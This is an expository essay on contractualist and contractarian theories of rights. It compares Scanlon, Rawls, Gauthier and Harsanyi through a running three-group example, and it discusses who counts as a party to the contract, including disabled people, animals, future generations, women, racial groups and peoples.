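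Scanlon thought that defending a right usually means saying how people or institutions would behave without it, arguing that this would be unacceptable, and explaining how the right would change things. He thought most rights aim at an acceptable distribution of control over important parts of our lives. So, unlike Harsanyi, he would not let the strength of people's preferences decide what rights they have. Even if a majority passionately wants everyone to practise its religion and the minority is lukewarm about religion, the minority has the same right to religious freedom.

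Suppose people may kill someone whenever doing so prevents more deaths elsewhere. A doctor could then kill a healthy woman and use her organs to save five patients. Everyone's chance of living a long life might even go up.

Scanlon gives two reasons why people would find this unacceptable. First, they are reluctant to add a new deadly danger to those they already face, even if it makes the old ones less dangerous. Joining a voluntary scheme, in which members are guaranteed an organ if they need one and agree to be killed if chosen as donors, would not be irrational. But the decision is too controversial, and the stakes are too high, for anyone to make it on everyone else's behalf. Second, people would mistrust the scheme. Someone who joins a voluntary scheme can find out who makes the decisions and what the safeguards are, but in a compulsory one she has to trust other people with her life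 for a slightly better chance of living somewhat longer.

A right not to be killed removes this danger while allowing a doctor to leave one patient untreated when five others need the same drug. But it does not stop a doctor from letting a patient die in order to get her organs. In 1978 Scanlon dealt with this by proposing a rule against withholding aid in order to benefit from the death. He later came to think that a doctor's intentions do not determine what the doctor may do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his later explanation is that prospective patients could reasonably reject any principle that lets doctors withhold treatment to obtain organs.

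Under Scanlon's test, however, all five patients can also object that they will die. The healthy woman's loss is no greater than theirs, so her right depends on the further reasons about control and mistrust. Scanlon worried that the reluctance to accept a new danger was close to a bias of the lucky against the unlucky, and he ended the essay by saying that neither reason seemed to him an adequate justification.

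### Forced labour and the three markets

C's right against forced labour is easier to establish, because she loses more from it than anyone else gains. The table shows how much each person gains or loses when one schedule replaces another.

| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced labour to market with a minimum | −2 | −3 | +4 |
| Market without a minimum to market with one | −1 | +1 | +1 |
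| Market with a minimum to highest minimum | −3 | −1 | +1 |

C can object to forced labour because she gets 0 under it and would get 4 under the market with a minimum. The largest objection to the market with a minimum comes from B, who would get 7 instead of 10. C's loss is larger and leaves her much worse off, so she can reasonably reject forced labour. Harsanyi's party chose forced labour because A and B would together lose 5 under the market with a minimum, which is more than the 4 C would gain, but Scanlon does not let us add their losses together. C can also object to being compelled to work for others, which the numbers don't measure.

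We can't choose among the other schedules from the numbers alone. If we add a minimum to the market, A loses one unit and C gains one. Their objections are equally strong if we consider only the size of each loss. C's is stronger if people who are worse off have stronger objections, but Scanlon makes this depend on how bad C's life is in absolute terms. If we then move to the highest minimum, A loses three more units and C gains one more, and it isn't obvious whether C's lower position makes up for the difference.

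The parties need to know what the units buy before they can decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon thinks it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when doing so takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. If a member of C on 3 units cannot afford medicine, and A would barely notice losing a unit, C has a claim to the minimum. A cannot just reply that the money is hers, because property rights must also rest on principles that no one could reasonably reject.

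This reasoning may have stronger implications than Scanlon intended. Elizabeth Ashford argues that it requires even great sacrifices when they prevent something much worse. By that argument, C could claim the highest minimum if life on 4 units is still desperate. Thomas Nagel suspects that when some people are very rich and others destitute, someone can reasonably reject every principle of aid. If 4 units are enough for a decent life, A has a better case for keeping the other three, unless her wealth gives her power over C. Scanlon considered such power one of the main reasons to object to large inequalities.

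Both kinds of market might survive even after the parties have considered all this. Scanlon expected several sets of principles to pass his test, because there are many acceptable ways to define duties such as keeping agreements or caring for others. He thought that convention should settle the choice, and that once a society had an acceptable convention, nobody could reasonably insist on ignoring it. Adams (2001) objects that if two complete sets of principles are both reasonable, and adopting one means rejecting the other, then it seems that people can reasonably reject either. Scanlon's appeal to convention answers this only if people who prefer the other set have no strong objection to the established one. Someone in C living without a minimum may well have a strong objection.

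### Saving five people or one

Barring people from adding up their objections protects C, but it creates a problem in rescue cases. In a case the Stanford Encyclopedia adapts from John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Each swimmer has the same objection to a principle that leaves her to die. None of the five can strengthen hers by citing the other four deaths, since those do not happen to her. A coin toss would give each swimmer an even chance, and any other method would give someone less. The lone swimmer therefore seems to have a right to a coin toss, although most people think the lifeguard should save the five.

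Some contractualists accept the coin toss. Others argue that one of the five swimmers has a further objection. A coin toss would be fair if there were one person on each rock. But if the lifeguard still tosses a coin when she is a second person on one of the rocks, he acts as though her life made no difference, so her claim should break the tie. The argument is appealing, but her claim breaks the tie only because someone else's claim has already balanced the lone swimmer's. A critic can fairly say that this adds claims together.

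The tie-break does not help when one person's loss is slightly larger than everyone else's. Parfit imagines a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for a hundred years less a day. The one person has the largest objection, so the rule against adding up different people's objections favours her. A contractualist could treat such nearly equal objections as tied, but a day of agony is a serious harm even to someone who has suffered for decades.

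In another of Parfit's cases, everyone will die at 30 unless we help. We can give a woman called Blue forty more years, or we can give five more years each to her and as many as a million others. Comparing individuals one at a time favours giving Blue the forty years, which Parfit thinks is clearly wrong. He suggests letting people combine their objections while giving more weight to those who are worse off. A modest number of people facing ten days of pain each would still not outweigh someone facing 100 days, but a large enough number could. Scanlon answered that dropping his restrictions would make the theory much more demanding, which is a real drawback but does not make the result in Blue's case easier to accept.

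### Risks spread over many people

In a large city, careful drivers will sometimes kill people. Suppose one of them kills Bob, who has benefited all his life from driving. If we compare objections after the outcome, Bob's death outweighs the inconvenience that anyone else would suffer without cars. People would then have a right that nobody drive, or do anything else that will eventually kill someone. If we compare objections beforehand, Bob faces a tiny risk and can expect large benefits, so he has no reasonable objection to a principle that permits careful driving. Scanlon compared objections after the outcome in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), but he and most other contractualists now compare them beforehand or combine the two.

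Comparing risks and benefits beforehand does not answer everyone's objection. An Amish farmer who rejects modern life may live under a flight path and be at risk from falling debris without benefiting from flying. A contractualist can answer that he benefits from a broader principle that lets people live as they choose, even when this puts others at a small risk. Under that principle, he has a right against large or careless risks, but not against every risk that brings him no benefit.

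The timing also affects claims to help. Suppose 100 workers are in a field with a hidden mine. It will seriously injure one of them unless Z disarms it, and Z will certainly catch pneumonia if she does. Pneumonia counts as a loss of 1 and the injury as a loss of 10. Beforehand, each worker has a 1 per cent chance of being injured, which is an expected loss of 0.1. Z would lose 1, so her objection is stronger and she may refuse. Afterwards, one worker has lost 10 to spare Z a loss of 1, so his objection is much stronger than hers. The workers therefore have a right to Z's help only if we judge objections by how things will turn out for the person who is injured.

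C's right against forced labour can disappear in the same way. Harsanyi's party could agree to force one person in a million to work so that everyone else gained slightly. Comparing people's objections beforehand leads to the same choice if nobody knows who will be forced to work. If the objections are compared afterwards, the labourer's easily outweighs anyone else's objection to giving up a slight gain.

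Contractualists who combine the approaches try to permit driving without permitting this. Frances Kamm compares two ambulance policies. Under one, ambulances speed because speeding saves five patients for every pedestrian they kill. Under the other, a driver must not brake for a pedestrian in front of her if the delay would kill the five patients inside. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second, although the odds beforehand may be the same. But comparing objections afterwards does not by itself explain the pedestrian's right to have the driver brake, since the patients die if the driver does so. The pedestrian needs a further objection to being killed for their sake, like that of the woman whose organs could save five people. A person chosen for forced labour could make a similar objection, even if her chance of being chosen was one in a million.

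### Whether "reasonable" already includes the rights

Scanlon does not allow "it is wrong" or "it violates my rights" as an objection, because his test determines what is wrong by comparing objections. If C could reject forced labour because it violates her rights, the test would assume what it is supposed to establish. She has to point to what the principle does to her, such as leaving her with nothing or putting other people in control of her work.

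Scanlon also has to say what makes an objection reasonable. In 1982 he conceded that his theory does not reduce reasonableness to something simpler, such as self-interested choice. He aimed only to describe the idea clearly and show how it helps us understand the rest of morality. In *What We Owe to Each Other*, a review of Scanlon's book, Liao notes that Scanlon also recognised that his formula might seem empty, because every plausible moral theory tries to offer grounds that others could not reasonably reject.

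Scanlon gives the formula content by allowing only personal objections and comparing them one at a time, but he then has to defend those limits. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, considers a utilitarian who, like Sidgwick, thinks it self-evidently rational to aim at the greatest good. She might think it reasonable to reject any principle that produces less good than another. Scanlon can reply that she is not objecting on her own behalf, and that a principle has to be justifiable to each person. This reply describes the disagreement accurately but gives her no independent reason to accept his side.

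The charge of circularity is also more serious for some rights than for others. C can explain most of her objection to forced labour by how much she loses and how little she has left, without mentioning rights. The woman whose organs could save five patients cannot do this, because each patient stands to lose as much as she does. She has to say that control over her own body matters more than their need for it, and a critic may suspect that this merely restates the right. Scanlon can answer that people have reason to want control over their bodies whether or not anyone recognises a right to it, just as they have reason to want to choose their own religion under a government that forbids it. But the patients have reason to want to live, and someone who already believes in the woman's right will find it much easier to conclude that her reason is stronger.

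## Who is counted among the parties

Gauthier's bargain and Scanlon's test both protect C from forced labour because she can refuse it. Suppose a theorist instead describes an agreement between only A and B, with the same four schedules.

| Schedule | A | B | Worst position | Average | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced labour of C | 12 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 64 |
| Market without a minimum | 11 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 28 |
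| Market with a minimum | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8.5 | 30 |
| Highest minimum | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 12 |

When C is left out of the parties, all five rules allow A and B to force her to work, although they gave different results about her rights when she was included. Maximin, the average and the Nash product all select forced labour. So does Gauthier's rule, because A and B each get the most they could claim and neither has to concede anything. Scanlon's test also permits it, because neither A nor B has reason to object.

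The people who make the agreement, the people whose interests they represent, and the people who end up with rights can be different groups. Infants do not deliberate in the original position, but Rawls's parties represent them and choose principles that protect them. A foreign trader might have rights although nobody represents her, because the parties want her goods. The weaker side in Buchanan's slave contract takes part in the agreement but gets little more than subsistence.

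### People who cannot work

C at least has labour to offer, but some people do not. In *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum (2003) describes Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Kittay. Sesha is in her late twenties and has cerebral palsy and severe intellectual disabilities. She sways to music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read, and other people have to wash, dress and feed her.

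Gauthier's bargainers gain nothing by including Sesha. Supporting her would take resources from them, and she can neither offer anything in return nor make trouble if they refuse. Gauthier accepted this implication, writing that people who lower a society's average well-being are "not party to the moral relationships grounded by a contractarian theory". Sesha therefore has no claim to support. She may not even have a right that others refrain from harming her, because Gauthier thought his proviso had no rationale among people who do not expect to benefit from one another.

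Rawls's veil of ignorance keeps the parties from knowing their talents, and it seems it could equally keep them from knowing whether they can work. Brian Barry found it bizarre that Rawls, who thought natural abilities morally arbitrary, treated serious illness as a special difficulty. But Rawls stipulated that the parties represent only "fully cooperating members of society over a complete life", so they know that they do not represent anyone with a severe permanent disability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013), they therefore have no self-interested reason to provide for such people, and some reason not to, since the people they do represent would bear the cost. Rawls left the matter to legislators, who would know how common these disabilities were and how much care cost. In *Political Liberalism* he granted that his theory "may fail"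 on this problem.

Nussbaum traces the difficulty to several of Rawls's commitments. Rawls compares people's positions by income and wealth, which do not show how much care they need. He describes persons by their capacity for moral and prudential reasoning, which Sesha lacks. He also adopts Hume's idea that justice applies among people of roughly equal power who cooperate for mutual advantage. Another contract theorist could measure advantage or describe persons differently, but Nussbaum thinks the assumption of rough equality is harder to give up because the whole tradition relies on it.

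Kittay adds that care does not appear on Rawls's list of primary goods. This omission affects many more people than Sesha. Nussbaum cites US government figures from 1998 showing that 22.4 million households, nearly one in four, were providing home care for a relative or friend over fifty. Rawls does not exclude old people from his agreement, since most of them have worked. But his list gives them no claim to be washed and fed when they need it, and no support to the people who do this work, most of whom are women.

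A defender of Rawls might answer that disabled people can contribute when society makes it possible, and Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, accepts this for many of them. A person who uses a wheelchair can work if buildings have ramps and buses have lifts, so Rawls has no reason to leave her out. Stark is concerned with people who could not take part even in a society that made every adjustment its technology allowed, such as some people with severe brain or spinal cord injuries. Someone with a spinal injury may have both moral powers, which Rawls says are enough to make her an equal member of society. He therefore owes her a justification for the principles that govern her, yet nobody represents her when the parties choose them.

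Stark rejects the obvious remedy, which is to let the parties suppose that they might be unable to work. She thinks they would still choose the difference principle, but it would then distribute income without considering whether people had helped to produce it or had unusual needs. Kenneth Arrow pointed out a further danger in 1973. Suppose a fourth group, D, gets 1 unit while everyone else gets at least 5, and an expensive medical procedure could raise D to 1.1 but would bring everyone else down to 1.2. The difference principle would require the procedure.

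Stark therefore keeps Rawls's assumption in the original position and drops it at the next stage of his theory, when delegates write a constitution. The delegates suppose that they might be unable to work, so they guarantee a social minimum that covers needs such as food, clothing, shelter and transport. The minimum must not be so large that it lowers the prospects of the worst-off workers. People who can never work thus gain a constitutional right to support, and Stark assumes that they also have the basic liberties. But they have no claim under the difference principle, and Stark doubts that fair equality of opportunity can apply to them. Stark leaves health care aside, as Rawls did, although many disabled people's need for it is hard to separate from their other basic needs.

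It seems odd to let a delegate imagine that she is disabled but forbid a party in the original position to do so. Stark's reason is that workers have a special claim to what they help produce. But a party who did not know whether she could work might not agree to give workers this advantage, so the argument needs support from outside the original position. Stark also notes that Rawls treated his early conclusions as provisional. If the difference principle left too little for adequate care, theorists would have to revise it.

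Christie Hartley and others interpret cooperation more broadly, so that most people with serious physical disabilities count as cooperating. Sean Aas suggests that complying with a society's basic institutions is itself a contribution. These proposals give disabled people more than Stark's does, because all of Rawls's principles apply to anyone who counts as cooperating. However, the parties may then face Arrow's problem. For people with severe intellectual disabilities, Hartley describes an agreement in which the parties build trust instead of bargaining hard, and others represent those who cannot take part.

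Henry Richardson goes further and argues that the original position does not need a reciprocity requirement. Nussbaum concedes that his version largely avoids the exclusion, but she doubts that it is still a contract theory if the parties need not be roughly equal or give anything back.

### Animals

Rawls thought that people owe animals "compassion and humanity", but he placed animals outside his theory of justice because they cannot reciprocate. Peter Carruthers defended a similar view in *The Animals Issue* (1992). He argued that if moral rules are those that rational agents would choose to govern their dealings with one another, the agents have no reason of their own to give rights to creatures that could never take part in the agreement. On this view, someone who torments a dog may still act wrongly, because tormenting it shows a cruel character, but the dog has no claim against her.

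Carruthers did not want this argument to deny rights to infants and people with dementia. He argued that rational agents would protect every human being, because a rule that made rights depend on rationality would invite abuse and would be intolerable to people whose relatives might fail the test.

Mark Rowlands replied in the late 1990s that Rawls's own reasoning requires the veil to hide more. It hides people's sex and talents because they did nothing to earn them, so it should also hide their species and capacity to reason, which they did nothing to earn either. A party who might turn out to be a hen has strong reason to reject factory farming, since paying more for eggs is a small loss compared with life in a cage.

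On this version, a hen gains a right against close confinement and perhaps a right not to be killed for food. Most of Rawls's primary goods are of no use to her, since she cannot vote or choose an occupation, so the parties also need another measure of benefit, such as freedom from pain. They can reasonably limit their concern to creatures that feel, because a party who turned out to be a stone would have no interests to protect. Maximin would still be hard to use, because some wild animals live such short and painful lives that parties who considered only the worst position might have to devote most of a society's resources to them.

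A follower of Rawls can answer that the veil hides only facts that would bias a choice of terms among people who can keep those terms, which a hen cannot do. Rowlands can accept this and still ask why only those who can follow a rule should benefit from it, since Rawls's parties protect infants, who cannot follow rules either.

### People who do not exist yet

People born three centuries from now depend heavily on what people do today, but can do nothing in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that contractarians therefore cannot explain obligations to them. Gauthier pointed out that generations overlap, so everyone cooperates with some older and some younger people, and the young have reason to insist on terms they can later offer their own successors. This gives people some protection against neglect that causes harm within a lifetime or two. It works less well against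 buried waste that will leak in three hundred years, since each generation before then can pass the danger on without suffering.

Rawls's parties all belong to one generation but do not know which. If they cared only about themselves, they would have no reason to save, because their choice cannot change what earlier generations saved. In 1971 he supposed that they were heads of families who cared about their descendants. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position*, he had them assume that all earlier generations followed the principles the parties were choosing. A party who wants her generation to save very little must then accept that her ancestors saved very little too.

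The parties cannot use the difference principle to decide how much to save. Suppose every generation will have 4 units per person if nobody saves. If the first generation gives up 1, every later generation will have 8. The first generation would have 3, less than anyone would have had without saving, so the difference principle forbids saving. Rawls used a separate savings principle, under which each generation puts aside enough to establish just institutions and keep them going. Future people therefore have a claim to inherit working institutions and the means to maintain them, but no claim to be richer than their predecessors.

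Scanlon's test can include future people more directly. Anyone planning a power plant that will leak radiation can ask whether the people it will harm could reasonably object. But the test is harder to apply when the decision also determines who will exist. In an example from Parfit, Mary has a rare condition, so a child she has in winter will suffer serious ailments but still have a life worth living. If she waited until summer, she would have a healthy child, but waiting would be mildly inconvenient, so she chooses winter. The winter child has trouble objecting, because he would not exist if she had waited, and the summer child cannot object because he never exists.

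Large policies also affect who is born, because they change which people meet and when they have children. A society that uses up its natural resources may later contain hardly anyone who would have existed if it had conserved them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Rahul Kumar argues that the winter child can object on grounds other than lost well-being, because Mary owed a certain respect to her future child, whoever that turned out to be, and failed to show it to him. Parfit was not persuaded. He would instead let existing people appeal to impartial reasons for caring how well future lives go. This allows us to criticise Mary, but if everyone has the same impartial reasons, contractualism may end up with the same principles as rule consequentialism, which judges rules by their overall results. Parfit's proposal also gives the winter child no claim of his own, which is a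 serious drawback for anyone trying to explain the child's rights.

Human extinction is an even more extreme case. If people ignore a danger and humanity dies out, there will be no later people who could reject the principle they followed.

A veil of ignorance does not obviously help either. If the parties know that they will exist, they have no self-interested reason to care whether more people do. If they do not know this, they have reason to favour a very large population to improve their chances of existing.

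### Trustees and unequal standing

Sesha, a hen and a person born in 2300 cannot speak for themselves in an agreement, so many theorists propose that trustees do it for them. Rawls's parties already act as trustees, so this would change his theory very little. Stark uses trustees for people who lack the moral powers, an idea she credits to Hartley. Scanlon suggests them as one way to include animals. A hen's trustee could object to the cage, and that objection seems much stronger than anyone's objection to more expensive eggs.

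Trustees help only if the strength of a person's claim decides the outcome. Sesha's trustee could not offer Gauthier's bargainers any contribution from her or make a credible threat on her behalf, so they would have no reason to listen. Francis and Silvers (2005), in *Justice through trust*, examine how picturing the contract as a hostile bargain has excluded disabled people. They think an agreement built on trust can include people who would have no power in a bargain.

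A trustee also has to know what to ask for. Francis and Silvers argue in later work that many people with severe cognitive disabilities can work out their own idea of a good life with help from others. But in a hypothetical agreement, the philosopher has to imagine this process. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on disability questions how well philosophers can imagine such different lives, just as feminists questioned whether men could represent women. The difficulty is greater with animals, although a hen's desire to avoid pain is easy to recognize.

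The agreement also cannot settle who gets a trustee, because theorists must appoint the trustees before it starts. A theorist who appoints one for Sesha but not for a tree must already think that Sesha's interests matter in a way that a tree's do not. Utilitarians similarly say that torturing a dog is wrong because the dog suffers, and that asking whether someone could justify the torture to its trustee adds nothing. A contractualist can reply that "wrong" has more than one sense, that Scanlon is interested in what people can justify to one another, and that torturing a dog is wrong in a different sense because nobody can justify anything to a dog. This position is consistent, but it no longer derives the dog's protection from an agreement.

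A contractarian could instead refuse to appoint trustees and accept that moral standing is unequal. C already lost her right to a minimum when A seized power, and if she could no longer help or harm the others at all, they would have no reason to grant her any rights. Gauthier wrote that talk of helping disabled people to lead productive lives conceals the real issue when the services they need cost more than they could ever produce.

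Some contractarians look for a selfish reason to protect everyone. Lawrence Becker argues that even a "tough crowd" of hard bargainers would provide for disabled people, because they know that they and the people they love are vulnerable. *The Disabled Contract*, a book on severe intellectual disability, is more sceptical. *Disability and Contractual Expectations* summarises the book's argument that contract theorists either fail to give people with such disabilities a robust moral status or make that status derivative or contingent.

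This criticism seems right about Becker's bargainers. An adult may worry about a future brain injury, but she knows she was not born with Sesha's condition. Sesha's rights would therefore depend largely on other people's affection for her, and an abandoned child might have nobody to insist on her rights.

Rawls avoids such a sliding scale by giving equal standing to everyone who has the moral powers to a minimum degree, but a person slightly below that minimum may have no standing at all. Stark, in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, argues that all persons are owed justice whether or not they can cooperate, and that the demand for reciprocity applies only to those who are not dependent on others. This protects people whose disabilities are physical, but a theorist who defines persons by the moral powers still needs another basis for Sesha's claims.

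### Women and the heads of families

A theorist can also leave people out by choosing the wrong unit to represent. If Rawls's parties are heads of families, they may pay attention to how much each family has and overlook how its members divide it. One couple might split 20 units of resources equally, while in another the husband might take 15 and leave his wife 5. A party who compares only family totals would see no difference between these marriages.

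In 1987 the political philosopher Susan Okin objected that Rawls's heads of families must be men, and that wives "go completely unrepresented in the original position". The Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement replies that Rawls wrote of heads in the plural, which could include both parents, and that the parties do not know their own sex. A party who might turn out to be a wife has reason to care how wives fare in marriage. The revised savings argument also no longer requires the parties to be heads of families. These are good answers to the claim that nobody represents women, but Okin also objected that Rawls's principles do not apply inside the family, where much of the injustice occurs.

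Rawls answered that the principles of justice limit families from outside. A wife has the same basic liberties and fair opportunities as her husband, which he cannot take away. Rawls agreed that women have long borne an unjust share of the work of raising children, and thought that society should equalise the burden or compensate them. He wrote that the law should entitle a wife who raises children to an equal share of her husband's income during the marriage and, if they divorce, to half of the increase in the family's assets.

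This would give a wife substantial economic rights, but Rawls did not say whether she could enforce her share while still married, or whether the couple could agree to waive it. He also let couples decide how to divide the work at home, because he thought freedom of association protected that choice. If a wife has agreed to do almost all of it, she may have no legal complaint, even when girls in her society grow up expecting to make such agreements. Okin's criticism is strongest here, since the family is where children are supposed to develop a sense of justice.

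### Agreements among men and among white people

Carole Pateman argued in *The Sexual Contract* (1988) that the classical contract theorists described how free and equal men agreed to set up a government, but left out that the men's freedom included authority over women. Women did not take part in the original agreement, yet most of these theorists expected them to enter marriage contracts, which assumed that women could consent but gave husbands power over their wives. Pateman doubted that adding women to the contract would be enough, because she thought contracts could create subordination as well as freedom.

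Charles Mills made a related argument about race in *The Racial Contract* (1997). He described a partly explicit, partly tacit agreement in which white people recognised one another as full persons and treated everyone else as less than persons. They could then take other people's land and labour while professing that all men were equal. In the running example, this corresponds to the agreement between A and B to make C work. Mills used the contract to explain how real societies came about, so his agreement does not show what people ought to accept.

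Women and enslaved people could reason and work, and others exploited their work, so they were not left out for the reasons contractarians give for leaving out Sesha. Putting them behind Rawls's veil secures their basic liberties in the society the parties design. But Mills thought the veil could not settle what an unjust society owes its victims. Rawls's parties assume that everyone will comply with their principles, so they have no reason to consider how to repair centuries of racial injustice. Mills wanted a theory that starts from this history and includes compensation.

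The Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement defends Rawls by distinguishing between identifying injustice and repairing it. We can use principles for a perfectly just society to judge which existing practices are unjust and how unjust they are, and work out how to repair them in a later theory. The supplement argues that critics such as Mills also need universal principles to identify injustice.

This is a reasonable defence, but C's descendants could know that forced labour was unjust and still not know whether they can claim land, money or an apology, or from whom. If the parties knew that their society had once forced C to work, but not which group they belonged to, they would have reason to add a right to repair, which is missing from the schedule chosen for a society in which no one has ever broken the rules.

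### Peoples in place of persons

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls used the original position a second time, to find principles for relations between countries. The parties now represent whole political societies, which he called peoples. Each people has the same number of representatives, whatever its population, and the representatives do not know how large, rich or well supplied with natural resources their society is. Their main concern is to keep their own society just.

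Rawls argued that representatives of liberal peoples would agree to at least eight principles. Peoples must respect one another's independence and equality, keep treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and observe limits on how they fight. They must also honour human rights and assist "burdened" peoples, whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. Rawls thought "decent" peoples would accept the same principles. These societies are usually hierarchical and undemocratic, but they respect human rights and aim at the common good.

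The human rights on which the representatives agree form a much shorter list than the rights that Rawls's parties choose for their own society.

| Subject | Citizens of a just liberal society | Everyone, under *The Law of Peoples* |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Basic needs, met before the other principles apply | Life, including subsistence and security |
| Work | Freedom of the person and free choice of occupation | Freedom from servitude and forced occupation |
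| Belief | Equal liberty of conscience and freedom of thought | Enough liberty of conscience for some freedom of religion and thought |
| Property | Personal property | Personal property |
| Law | The rights and liberties of the rule of law | Like treatment of like cases |
| Politics | Equal political liberties of roughly equal worth | Not listed |
| Opportunity | Fair equality of opportunity | Not listed |
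| Income and wealth | Inequalities must benefit the least advantaged | No claim above subsistence |

In either column, C has a right against forced labour. But if she lives in a decent hierarchical society, its rulers do not violate her human rights by denying her an equal vote, reserving high office for members of another group and leaving her with just enough to live on.

The change of parties partly explains why the list is so short. A representative protects her own people's institutions, so she has no direct reason to secure a vote for someone in another country. Rawls also used human rights to help determine when outsiders may intervene. They may intervene against "outlaw" regimes that violate these rights, but the principle of non-intervention protects decent peoples. A longer list could give liberal countries grounds to interfere in many more societies. This is a good reason to keep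 the list of rights that justify intervention short, but it doesn't show that C has no moral claim to an equal vote, because a person can have a right even when foreigners should not use force to protect it.

Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge argued for a single original position that represents every individual in the world. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz noted that countries trade, invest and depend on common institutions, so the world economy resembles the scheme of cooperation to which Rawls applied his domestic principles. He also argued that oil and fertile land are distributed as arbitrarily as natural talents. Pogge's *Realizing Rawls* (1989) argues that the veil should hide a person's nationality for the same reason it hides the class she was born into, which is that she did not choose it.

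Nationality strongly affects how people live. Nussbaum quotes United Nations figures showing that the ratio between incomes in the richest and poorest countries grew from about 3 to 1 in 1820 to 72 to 1 in 1992. Suppose that in a second society the highest sustainable minimum gives the three groups 4, 3 and 2 units. A party behind a global veil might end up with only 2, so under maximin she would choose transfers from the first society as long as they raised the lowest position anywhere. Rawls's duty of assistance requires help only until the second society can support a just or decent government.

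Rawls resisted a global difference principle because he thought distributive justice depends on shared political institutions, which play a fundamental part in shaping people's abilities and aims. He also imagined two societies that start with equal wealth. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower, more pastoral life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first society to support the second.

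This seems fair to the people who chose the slower life, but their grandchildren did not choose it. Within a country, Rawls does not let children's opportunities depend entirely on their parents' decisions, so he needs a reason to allow this between countries. Shared institutions might provide one, since citizens make and enforce laws together. Beitz can answer that trade rules and property in natural resources are also enforced institutions, and that people in poor countries have to live under them.

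Nussbaum doubts that a better contract will solve the problem. In a lecture published by the Don Dunstan Foundation (2018), she argues that we cannot explain global justice as a bargain for mutual advantage among similarly placed parties. She would start from what everyone needs to live a full human life, and treat fellowship as a purpose of cooperation alongside mutual advantage. Her objection applies more clearly to an agreement among countries than to Pogge's version, in which each party has to consider the needs of the poorest person in the world because they might turn out to be that person.

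A global original position of individuals would also lengthen the list of human rights. A party who might live in a hierarchical society has the same reasons as a party in Rawls's domestic agreement to want an equal vote and full liberty of conscience. Rawls could object that this imposes liberal ideas on peoples who do not share them and have decent institutions of their own. But some members of such a society may strongly want an equal vote, and in his agreement among peoples, nobody represents them separately from the society that denies them one.

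## What the parties choose among, and whether they can agree on one answer

After deciding whom the parties represent, a theorist must still decide which schedules of rights to offer them. In the running example, the theorist can change the result under each rule for choosing by leaving out a particular schedule.

| Rule | All four schedules | Forced labour removed | Market with a minimum removed | Highest minimum removed |
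|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Highest minimum | Highest minimum | Highest minimum | Market with a minimum |
| Average utility (Harsanyi) | Forced labour | Market with a minimum | Forced labour | Forced labour |
| Nash's and Gauthier's bargaining rules | Market with a minimum | Market with a minimum | Market without a minimum | Market with a minimum |

Harsanyi's party forces C to work if that option is on the menu, and otherwise gives C a guaranteed minimum. The bargainers choose a market with a minimum if it is on the menu. If it isn't, they choose the market without a minimum over the highest minimum. The highest minimum has a smaller Nash product, and A would give up a larger share of her greatest possible gain under it than C would under the market without a minimum.

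People choose something else when their first choice is unavailable, and the theorist decides which options the parties have. A critic can therefore ask why they have these options and no others. Even Gaus and Thrasher, who defend Rawls's early appeal to rational choice in *Rational choice and the original position*, count the conditions that determine the available options as part of the justification.

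### Rawls's list

Rawls would have liked the parties to choose among all possible conceptions of justice. He gave up on this because he saw no way to describe them all, because the parties might overlook the best one, and because there may be no best one to find. He gave them a short list instead:

- his own two principles
- mixed conceptions, which keep the equal basic liberties but replace all or part of the second principle with average utility, in some versions with a guaranteed minimum or a limit on inequality
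- total utility, average utility, and perfectionism, which tells society to promote human excellence
- intuitionist views, which balance several principles against one another without ranking them

Rawls also listed three forms of egoism, only to exclude them because they either name a particular person or leave conflicting claims unranked.

The parties compare the conceptions two at a time and agree on the one that wins all its comparisons.

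An argument of this kind can show only that Rawls's principles are better than the others on the list. Rawls acknowledged this and called the procedure unsatisfactory, because there might be a better set that nobody has formulated. But he thought it was good enough for finding a conception of justice that could support democratic institutions and compare well with the known alternatives.

Rawls also kept off the list any conception that recommends different principles in different circumstances, such as one set for poor societies and another for rich ones, because he thought it would hide the deeper principle that explains the difference. His own priority of liberty seems to have this form, since it applies only under reasonably favourable conditions, although he could point to the more general rule he uses elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later agreed that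 libertarian principles belonged on the list and argued that the parties would still choose his own.

### Average utility above a guaranteed minimum

Mixed conceptions are the hardest rivals for Rawls to defeat. He concentrated on one he called restricted utility, which guarantees the basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and a decent minimum, and maximises average utility within those limits. It differs from his own principles only in replacing the difference principle.

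In the example, the basic liberties rule out forced labour. If the required minimum is 4 units or less, restricted utility selects the market with a minimum, which has an average of 7. The difference principle selects the arrangement with the highest minimum, which has an average of 6. Rawls could not use his strongest arguments here, because both conceptions protect liberty. He also could not use maximin, because people could live with the worst outcome under either conception.

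Rawls objected that mixed conceptions leave too much to intuition. Someone has to set the minimum, and in the example, raising it from 4 to 5 changes the choice. Another mixed conception he considered takes the average and subtracts some fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's shares are spread. Subtracting half of it gives the market with a minimum a score of 5.78 and the highest minimum 5.59. Subtracting all of it gives them 4.55 and 5.18, which reverses the order. Rawls suspected that people who pick such numbers by intuition may be relying on the difference principle without realising it.

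The difference principle does give a more definite answer than the mixed view, but Rawls can't reject a conception just because it requires judgement, since his own first principle leaves people to judge which of two conflicting liberties matters more. He also objected that utility is hard to measure and compare. A defender of the mixed view could meet this by maximising average income, instead of utility, above the minimum.

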